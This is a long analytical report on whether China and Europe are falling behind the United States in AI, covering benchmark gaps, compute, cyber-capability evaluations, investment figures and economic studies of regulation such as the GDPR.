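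Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, called the gap "effectively closed" in April 2026. The index relies on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March.

That percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's scale has no meaningful zero. The difference in points is more useful, since a 400-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer by ten to one. If the leader scores about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is roughly 40 points, and its answer wins 56% of the votes. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points (Fortune, 2026), enough to win about 85% of the votes.

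Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads Chinese open-weight models and tests them on its own servers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score. The latest results come from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places, and the best Chinese model was twelfth.

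| Source | Date | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | March 2026 | Best models on Arena | 2.7%, or roughly 40 points |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max (153) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161) | 8 points, or about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 (47) and Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 18 points |

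The six-month lag in the Epoch row comes from comparing two models' scores from Epoch AI. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so the true lag could be a few months longer or shorter.

The gap seemed to shrink for much of the year. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

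On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the gap grew from four points in January to 18 in December. Part of this increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents. Chinese models do worse on both. But the gap also grew on the new version alone, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. Huxiu reported that the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. One strong Chinese release could reverse some of the increase. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

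### Why the tests disagree

A test can't show how far apart two models are if both answer almost everything correctly. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. When CAISI had both models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the checks and Mythos Preview passed 80%.

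CAISI had never published the software test, so no developer could have trained a model on it. Z.ai had placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on this test GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind the best closed ones on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap because developers of open-weight models seem to optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

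Developers can also choose which tests to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). The British and American governments' testing institutes then had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, whereas the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

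Some of the widest gaps between American and Chinese models appear on realistic work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* measures how often a model completes a tax assignment well enough to satisfy 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 10.8% of attempts, the best Chinese model, Hy4 Preview, in 1.6%, and Kimi K3 in none. The American lead is large as a ratio, but none of these models is reliable enough for an accountant to leave the work to it.

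Huxiu's June analysis of how people use AI models found that Chinese developers had nearly or fully caught up in Chinese conversation, small models for personal computers, reading documents and making short videos. On long programming jobs, their models lost track of information or got stuck, and Huxiu estimated that catching up would take another one to two years. Someone who asks short questions in Chinese may therefore notice no gap.

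The size of the gap also depends on whether open or closed models are compared. CAISI tested open-weight Chinese models, but Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is sold only as a service, scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on Epoch's index. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have been four months behind closed models from any country, on average, since January 2026.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released to the public. Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview in April but released Fable 5 to the public only in June. A ranking of public models in May would have missed the best American model. Chinese developers may have unreleased models as well, and Anthropic believes they increasingly keep their best ones closed.

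Even a correct lag in months can mislead. Epoch AI found that the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a seven-month lag now means nearly twice the difference in ability that it did then. The lag also measures only how long ago American developers had what Chinese developers have now. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model, but Z.ai could take more or less than six months to match today's best model.

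### Europe on the same scales

Mistral is behind both American and Chinese companies on Epoch AI's index. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored 147, and DeepSeek had reached 139 that January. Medium 3 is a mid-sized model and more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what Mistral can do now. More recently, Mistral Large 4 scored 0% on Surge AI's tax test, as did Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. No European company is in the Artificial Analysis top ten.

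Europe is therefore too far behind to take the lead soon, whatever rules it adopts.

### Compute

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites an analysis of production plans that found Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage could halve even if Huawei made more chips, because Nvidia's production is growing so quickly.

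That comparison covers only the new chips of two companies. It leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon make, which increase the American advantage, and the many Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use, which reduce it. According to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's AI compute through 2025, and the Institute for Progress estimates that a quarter comes from remote access to data centres abroad. These are separate studies, so adding the two shares could be misleading.

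Anthropic also cites a study forecasting that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Some analysts already see a tenfold advantage, which suggests that they count compute differently from the study.

The difference between individual companies can be larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more.

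Installed capacity is harder to compare because many owners don't disclose what they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of March 2025, about 75% of the computing performance in its sample was in the United States, 15% was in China, and the remaining 10% was in Europe and everywhere else. The sample covered at most about a fifth of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal since.

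Models improve by roughly similar steps each time a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor, so a tenfold advantage in compute may be worth only a step or two. Chinese developers have also become more efficient and have copied from American models. But test scores don't measure how many customers a country can serve. Two countries with equally good models could still be very unequal if one can run ten times as many copies.

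### Adoption and talent

The United States doesn't clearly lead in adoption. Huxiu's June analysis reported that Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. ChatGPT was far ahead among consumers worldwide, while Doubao, the most popular assistant in China, had 155 million weekly users. The analysis predicted that Chinese models would need two to four years to win steady business from large companies around the world, mainly because of regulation and trust.

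American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones, according to a December commentary in ChinaTechNews. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. In the EU, Eurostat found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Adoption figures like this give equal weight to a company that drafts emails with a chatbot and one that has redesigned its factory, so they can't show which economy benefits most.

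Caixin Global (2026) reports that Chinese authors produced 41% of the top AI papers in the Stanford survey, but American developers built 50 leading models and Chinese developers built 30. The United States also had more high-impact patents.

America's lead in AI talent seems to depend heavily on immigration, which AI regulation barely affects. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 42% of the top fifth worked in the United States and 28% in China, but 18% had taken their first degree in the United States and 47% in China. These figures are old, and more Chinese researchers may have stayed at home since.

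### Whether a lead grows by itself

Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute turns into a lasting lead. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and discover better methods, and its models then do more of the research on their successors. Huxiu reported that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%. Each OpenAI researcher uses agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day, up from half a day. Neither figure measures how much faster the models improve as a result.

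A lead can be measured in ability or in time. Suppose American models are six months ahead and both sides improve by one point a month.

1. At the start, the American lead is six points.
2. American models become good enough to double the speed of research. Over the next six months they gain 12 points and Chinese models gain six, so the lead grows to 12 points.
3. Chinese models now reach the level at which American research sped up, and Chinese research doubles its speed too.
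4. Both sides gain two points a month, and the lead stays at 12 points.

China is still six months behind, because it needs six months to gain 12 points at the new speed. Self-improvement has doubled the lead in ability but has not changed the lead in time. The lead in time grows only if China gets less help from equally good models, for instance because it has too few chips to run thousands of AI researchers at once, which is plausible for a country with a tenth of the compute. The lead in time shrinks if Chinese developers can copy American discoveries.

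So far, individual companies haven't kept a long lead. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 was the best model on its index for about a year after March 2023, but the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If being ahead helped as much as Anthropic expects, the leading company should have pulled away. However, the leaders' closest competitors were other American companies with plenty of chips, so these short leads are better evidence about OpenAI and Google than about the United States and China. The recent increase on the Artificial Analysis index is what one would expect if American research had begun to speed itself up, but it could also come from a burst of releases.

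### Power from use across the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this debate puts too much weight on who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, make a country powerful only after many industries have learned to use them, which takes decades. The country that gains most is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to each industry, even if another country made the famous discoveries.

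In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in industrial chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American success in spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many kinds of manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans feared that it would overtake the United States. The United States did better at spreading computers through its economy, and Japan never became the leading economy.

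If AI follows this pattern, training programmes for engineers may matter more than the date of the next release. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, which would make AI Plus an attempt to fix an old weakness. The commentary in ChinaTechNews takes the opposite view of AI, so Ding's conclusion may not hold here.

Ding's theory is also limited because it relies on a few industrial revolutions, and none of those technologies could do research on its own successor. It may also fit military uses poorly, since Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new ability to find targets or control drone swarms within weeks. Ding and Anthropic are partly describing different kinds of power. A short lead could matter in a cyberattack but have almost no effect on productivity ten years later, so being first matters more to the security version of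 the falling-behind argument than to the economic one.

### What the Mythos lead bought

Mythos Preview is the best recent test of what a short lead can do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, who had access, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025.

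Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so some of Firefox's improvement may have come from the extra time and attention its developers gave to security that month.

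Being seven months ahead of a trend also doesn't mean being seven months ahead of competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack three weeks after Mythos Preview, according to Aesop Academy (2026). In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles but still trailed on writing exploits, scoring 41% compared with 57%.

Chinese developers took longer.

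| When | What others could do |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 completes the simulated attack |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 completes it in one of ten attempts |
| By mid-August 2026 | Four publicly released closed models have completed it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts |

Kimi K3's single success makes it look closer to the best models than it was. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The simulated network was also easy in some respects, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

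UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Once a closed model is released, defenders have to finish their repairs before someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

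A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a rival's. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the institute's projections, and the institute doesn't assume that open-weight models will soon make the same jump.

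A short lead was still valuable to defenders because a repaired flaw stays repaired after competitors catch up. But only people who install the update benefit, so a hospital running old software gains nothing from the lead. Attackers can also make lasting gains, because an intruder can keep stolen secrets long after losing the lead. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

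In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because it judged the model too capable at hacking to release immediately. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company spent two weeks testing the model with vetted security partners, then released the weights for anyone to download.

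## What the rivalry does to investment

Much of American developers' advantage in compute comes from higher spending. In the first half of 2026, four American companies spent about ten times as much on buildings and equipment as three of China's largest technology companies. Politicians in the United States, China and the European Union cite the rivalry to justify spending on AI. But Amazon would want to sell AI to businesses even if China had no AI industry. The evidence suggests that the rivalry affects what governments pay for, and which chips Chinese companies buy, more than it affects the size of the American investment boom.

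### Spending in the United States, China and Europe

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Capital spending by big technology companies, 2025 | Over $400 billion | About $65 billion | No cloud company of this size |
| The same, January to June 2026 | About $305 billion (four companies) | About $30 billion (three companies) | As above |
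| The same, expected for all of 2026 | $720–740 billion (four companies) | $139 billion | As above |
| Public money, yearly average | $1.7 billion (2013–2024) | $7.7 billion (2000–2023) | $0.3 billion (2013–2024) |

Private investment is money that venture capitalists and similar investors put into AI companies. The figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts the whole of Europe. Without Britain, the European total would be about $15 billion. The series excludes publicly traded companies, as Our World in Data notes, so it leaves out nearly everything Google or Tencent spends. It has no total for 2026 yet. Anthropic's public offering in November raised nearly four times Europe's private total for 2025, but the series wouldn't count it because it excludes money raised through public offerings.

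Capital spending goes on buildings and equipment, in this case mostly data centres and chips. The American figure for 2025 comes from the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Some of that has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The Chinese figures come from Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing*. The half-year total covers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu but not ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's biggest spenders.

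Adding the rows together would count some money twice. A startup may use its investors' money to rent computers from Amazon, which then spends it on another data centre.

Rhodium Group estimates that China spends 15% to 20% as much as the United States on AI construction. The gap in data centre capacity is smaller. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts in China, over 40% of the 56 gigawatts they expect in the United States by the end of the year. According to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, Goldman Sachs attributes the mismatch to much lower building costs in China and to the state doing a large part of the spending. Chinese data centres also hold fewer advanced chips, which are the most expensive part. The capacity comparison is uncertain because published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

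The figures for public money are the least comparable. Stanford HAI counts contracts and grants in the United States but only contracts in Europe, while the Chinese figure covers state investment funds that buy shares to make a profit. Averages over many years also hide recent growth. The European figure evidently leaves out most spending on supercomputers and the EU's "AI Factories". That spending should reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027, according to Ilan Kapoor's *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (2026).

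### What the headline sums contain

Governments and companies announce much larger amounts than these, often by combining several years of plans with money that they hope others will provide.

| Programme | Headline sum | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate (United States, January 2025) | $500 billion | The upper end of what private partners planned to invest by 2029; the lower end was $100 billion |
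| State venture capital fund (China, March 2025) | $138 billion | Money for AI and other technologies that Beijing hopes to raise over 20 years, partly from local governments and private investors |
| Computing networks (China) | 2 trillion yuan | Planned investment from 2026 to 2030 |
| InvestAI (EU, February 2025) | €200 billion | A target, with €150 billion of it to come from companies and private investors |
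| Seven gigafactories (EU, July 2026) | €30 billion | €10 billion of public money and €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract |
| Technological sovereignty (EU, November 2026) | At least €500 billion | Von der Leyen's estimate of what Europe needs, which is not a budget |

Stargate is a data-centre venture that OpenAI announced at the White House with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. One Stargate data centre can produce several headline figures. Suppose Oracle borrows $10 billion to buy chips, and OpenAI agrees to pay $15 billion over five years to use them. Newspapers can report a $10 billion loan, a $10 billion purchase and a $15 billion contract, but only $10 billion worth of chips has been bought. The real arrangements are similar. OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle that begins in 2027, and at the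 site described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres for all its customers in its 2026 financial year (Stan (2026), in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*), far less than the $500 billion planned for Stargate. In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed a warning that the partners still had to prove they could turn the plan into buildings. But in November Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract, after raising $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt, and its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete (Faisal (2026), in *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*).

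Guarantees inflate the totals further. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a promise that would cost Nvidia nothing unless the borrower failed to pay. Commitments are also much larger than current spending. Google spent $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had promised $924 billion in future purchases.

China's state funds overlap too. The third national chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In January 2025 it helped set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies, so adding the two amounts counts some of the money twice. The 2 trillion yuan for computing networks may also include spending by the state-owned telecoms companies, which Rhodium Group already counts in its total for China.

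Europe has had difficulty turning investment targets into spending. InvestAI and a related industry initiative aim to mobilise €40 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP, a target that the consultancy Capital Economics called largely aspirational, according to the Jordan Daily. EU imports of AI hardware have stayed flat in recent years while American imports have surged, according to an Oxford Economics study reported by the technology site digit.fyi. Since Europe imports most of its data-centre equipment, this suggests that little of the promised money has been spent on computers so far.

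The gigafactories are a more definite plan. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, and together they would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres (McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The Commission wants them running by the middle of 2028, according to Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*. Private partners must cover two-thirds of the €30 billion. The total, about $34 billion, is roughly what Meta spent between July and September 2026.

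### How rivalry could raise spending

Rivalry increases investment most directly through subsidies. China's funds and the EU's gigafactories both use public money to build capacity that private investors had not built on their own. Governments may also take a share of what they pay for. The EU will own part of each gigafactory's computing equipment for at least five years, in proportion to its contribution, while its private partners pay all the running costs (Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?*). In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised.

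In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, these contracts and the US government's stake in Intel come to less than 3% of what the biggest American technology companies invested that year.

Quicker approval can be worth more than a grant to a company that has already bought its chips, because it loses money every month that it waits for power. When the partners announced Stargate, Trump promised to use emergency powers to help them get electricity, and in July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to approve large data centres faster. The IEA found that American developers were planning their own gas-fired power stations because connections to the grid took so long.

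Investors might also lend more if they expected a government to rescue companies it considered strategic. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that a government guarantee could make the company's borrowing cheaper, but soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. Lenders may not entirely believe him, though it is difficult to know how much the hope of a rescue lowers a company's interest rate. Chinese labs have less reason to hope for one. Rhodium Group expects state money to keep going mainly to chips, not to the companies that train frontier models.

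Rivalry can also reduce investment. Tencent's capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while the US government kept changing its export controls. The controls also deprived Nvidia of sales that could have paid for more research.

### Markets and governments after DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, which cut the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Investors mostly feared that developers would need fewer chips, because DeepSeek had built a strong model so cheaply. The national rivalry seemed to matter much less to them, since Nvidia's shares should have risen if they had expected a Chinese success to set off a spending race.

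Over the next two weeks, Meta and Microsoft stood by their investment plans, while Google and Amazon announced large increases for 2025. This is consistent with a rivalry with China, but also with the companies' own explanation that cheaper AI would attract more users and so require more computers. DeepSeek's sudden popularity can't have caused Stargate, because the partners had announced it six days earlier.

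Governments treated DeepSeek as part of a contest between countries. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, but his administration's main response was to restrict exports. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Von der Leyen launched InvestAI two weeks after the fall in Nvidia's shares, though officials had probably been preparing a programme that large for longer. In China, Alibaba promised in February to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. DeepSeek had just shown that Chinese AI could attract customers around the world, so Alibaba had a commercial reason to invest as well as a patriotic one.

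### Customers, competitors and chips

American companies explain their spending to shareholders largely by pointing to customer demand. Amazon told its shareholders in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, partly because its Muse agent needs so much computing power. It expects to make Muse over ten times as efficient within a year. Both companies have some dealings with the military, but no defence budget could repay this much spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand behind that quarter's spending.

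Executives have good reason to stress customers when talking to shareholders and China when talking to Congress, but there is other evidence of customer demand. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that customers were taking new data-centre space as soon as builders finished it. The race among American companies would also continue without China.

Europe's experience suggests that fear of rivals isn't enough to produce an investment boom. Its leaders talk about falling behind at least as much as American ones do, and Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called access to gigafactory-scale computing "a strategic necessity". That fear has led to public programmes, but it hasn't made up for Europe's lack of large cloud companies with profits to invest. The ECB (2026) estimates that digital investment in the euro area grew by just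 over 60% between 2014 and 2025, while the American equivalent more than doubled.

In China, the rivalry's effect is easiest to see in what companies buy. ByteDance raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by at least 25% because of the AI boom and the rising price of memory chips. It also gave Chinese chips a larger share of the budget, to reduce geopolitical risk and heed Beijing's call (Feng, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026)). In November the United States tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Tencent then considered moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026)). Commercial developments don't explain that change, since industry executives expected the Chinese alternatives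 to slow their work.

Money limits Chinese developers too. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright of Rhodium Group thinks finance will probably matter more than chip controls in the long run. If he is right, a government that wants to know whether China will catch up should watch Chinese AI companies' revenue as closely as their chip supplies.

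### The costs, and the cost of spending too little

Critics object that if the United States, China and Europe each insist on having their own chips, data centres and models, they pay three times for much of the same research. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, a European Central Bank official argued that technological investment in leading countries also raises productivity abroad, so not every country has to invest as much. The official noted that euro-area payments to owners of American intellectual property had grown fivefold in a decade. An economist can see these payments as a good bargain because Europe gets the technology without paying for the failed experiments, but a government that fears losing access sees them as a measure of its dependence.

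The demand for energy is a more immediate problem. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand, up from 485 in 2025. American investment in gas-fired power tripled in 2025, largely because of data centres (Gabbatiss, *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power*, 2026). This demand for turbines has left fewer for other countries (IEA, *World Energy Investment 2026*, 2026). In Europe, data centres could add as much electricity demand as Spain has (Euronews, *Could Europe’s AI boom drive up your energy bills?*, 2026).

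A large new data centre can lower electricity prices where power stations have spare capacity, because it shares the fixed costs. The benefits to local people may still be small. Ilan Kapoor describes a planned German data centre that would use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. He wants developers to help pay for the grid and to give researchers and small firms access to any taxpayer-funded computers.

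Companies may also be building too much. The four big American spenders had $62 billion left over after capital spending in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier, and Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Five American companies raised $163 billion in net new debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that investors are still waiting to see when the spending will pay off.

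Full data centres show that customers want AI at today's prices, but some are startups paying with investors' money. If that money ran out, demand could fall quickly. The equipment is also short-lived: about 65% of Google's technical investment goes on servers and network equipment that it expects to use for only six years. Nineteenth-century railway investors lost fortunes too, but on tracks that people went on using for generations.

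Supporters of the spending reply that investing too little would do more harm than investing too much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the commercial version of this argument in July 2024, when he told investors that underinvesting was a far greater risk for the company than overinvesting. His argument did not depend on competition with China. The European Commission's version is about dependence, and in a June report it warned that relying on foreign cloud companies exposes European data to other governments and puts essential services at risk of interruption.

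This reply is stronger for some investments than for others. Suppose the EU's €10 billion for gigafactories would prevent a €100 billion loss if foreign suppliers cut Europe off. The money is then well spent if the chance of a cut-off is above 10%, even if the computers never make a profit. But the same reasoning could justify almost any budget if the imagined loss is large enough, so a government has to estimate both the loss and how much of it the spending would prevent. Those estimates are feasible for a reserve of computing power that keeps hospitals and banks running. They are much harder for a plan to match the United States, because even von der Leyen's €500 billion is less than four American companies expect to spend in 2026.

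## Whether regulation costs competitiveness

Europe has less money for AI than the United States and stricter digital rules, and many politicians think the rules helped cause the funding gap. This is the third premise of the falling-behind argument, that caution slows the cautious side. The World Bank report called the relationship between regulation and innovation "highly unclear", but economists have measured the effects of some European rules and found that they harmed companies, mainly small and new ones. The studies are therefore a better guide to how regulation affects start-ups than to how a safety law would affect OpenAI or DeepSeek.

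### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks about 4.1 million apps offered on Google's Play Store, quarter by quarter, from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and developers launched 47.2% fewer new ones afterwards. Of 650 German developers surveyed for the paper, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

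The apps that disappeared mostly had few users. The missing new apps were a bigger loss, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and the extra costs stopped some that would have. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting privacy gains that users don't notice.

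The GDPR protects Europeans' data wherever the developer is, so the study had hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. Launches also halved in Apple's store, which suggests Google's own policies weren't the cause, though another market-wide change could have contributed. The law's global reach also limits what the study can show about competitiveness. If American and European developers bear the same costs, users lose apps but neither side gains an advantage.

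The app market depends on many cheap experiments. Developers launched about 200,000 apps a quarter before the law, and a few weeks of legal work can make a small app not worth trying. A frontier AI developer spends too much on a model to abandon it over that kind of work. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are more like app developers, so the study is more relevant to the diffusion of AI than to who has the best model.

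### Investment in start-ups

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Suppose monthly deals rose from 100 to 104 in the EU and from 100 to 130 in the United States. Without the law, the EU would presumably have reached 130 too, so the estimated effect would be a 20% reduction, even though European deals rose.

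Early results from a study of GDPR and investment in European tech ventures, which ran to September 2018, showed 17.6% fewer deals a week and 39.6% less money in the average deal. In the published version, which used data from January 2014 to April 2019, the reduction in monthly deals was 26.1%, and about 31% for ventures that relied more on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

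The method assumes that European and American investment would have grown at the same rate without the law. A boom only in America would look the same as a European loss, but a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The effects were largest in the first six months, and the data stop less than a year after the law took effect, so some investors may have waited until they understood it. Some of the change lasted longer, though. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors also took part less often as the lead or only investor in European deals.

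This is good evidence for the economic version of the falling-behind argument because it measures a loss relative to a rival. It is weaker evidence about frontier models. A tally of deals counts a start-up's first million the same as a billion-euro investment in a company like Mistral, and Europe would need only two or three successful frontier developers to change its position.

### French companies with 49 employees

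Philippe Aghion, who has campaigned with Vestager for more European computing power, has studied how regulation affects innovation. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that size.

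Companies that are content to stay small might innovate less anyway, so the three economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports rose. Companies usually innovated more, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less. The economists estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

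The rules discouraged only small improvements. If a modest idea would take a company from 48 employees to 52, the duties that begin at 50 might cost more than the idea earns. Those duties hardly affect the decision of a company with a breakthrough, because it expects to grow far beyond 50 employees. Frontier AI is much more like the breakthrough. The result is more worrying for AI laws that exempt small firms, because a successful start-up may stay small to avoid the stricter rules.

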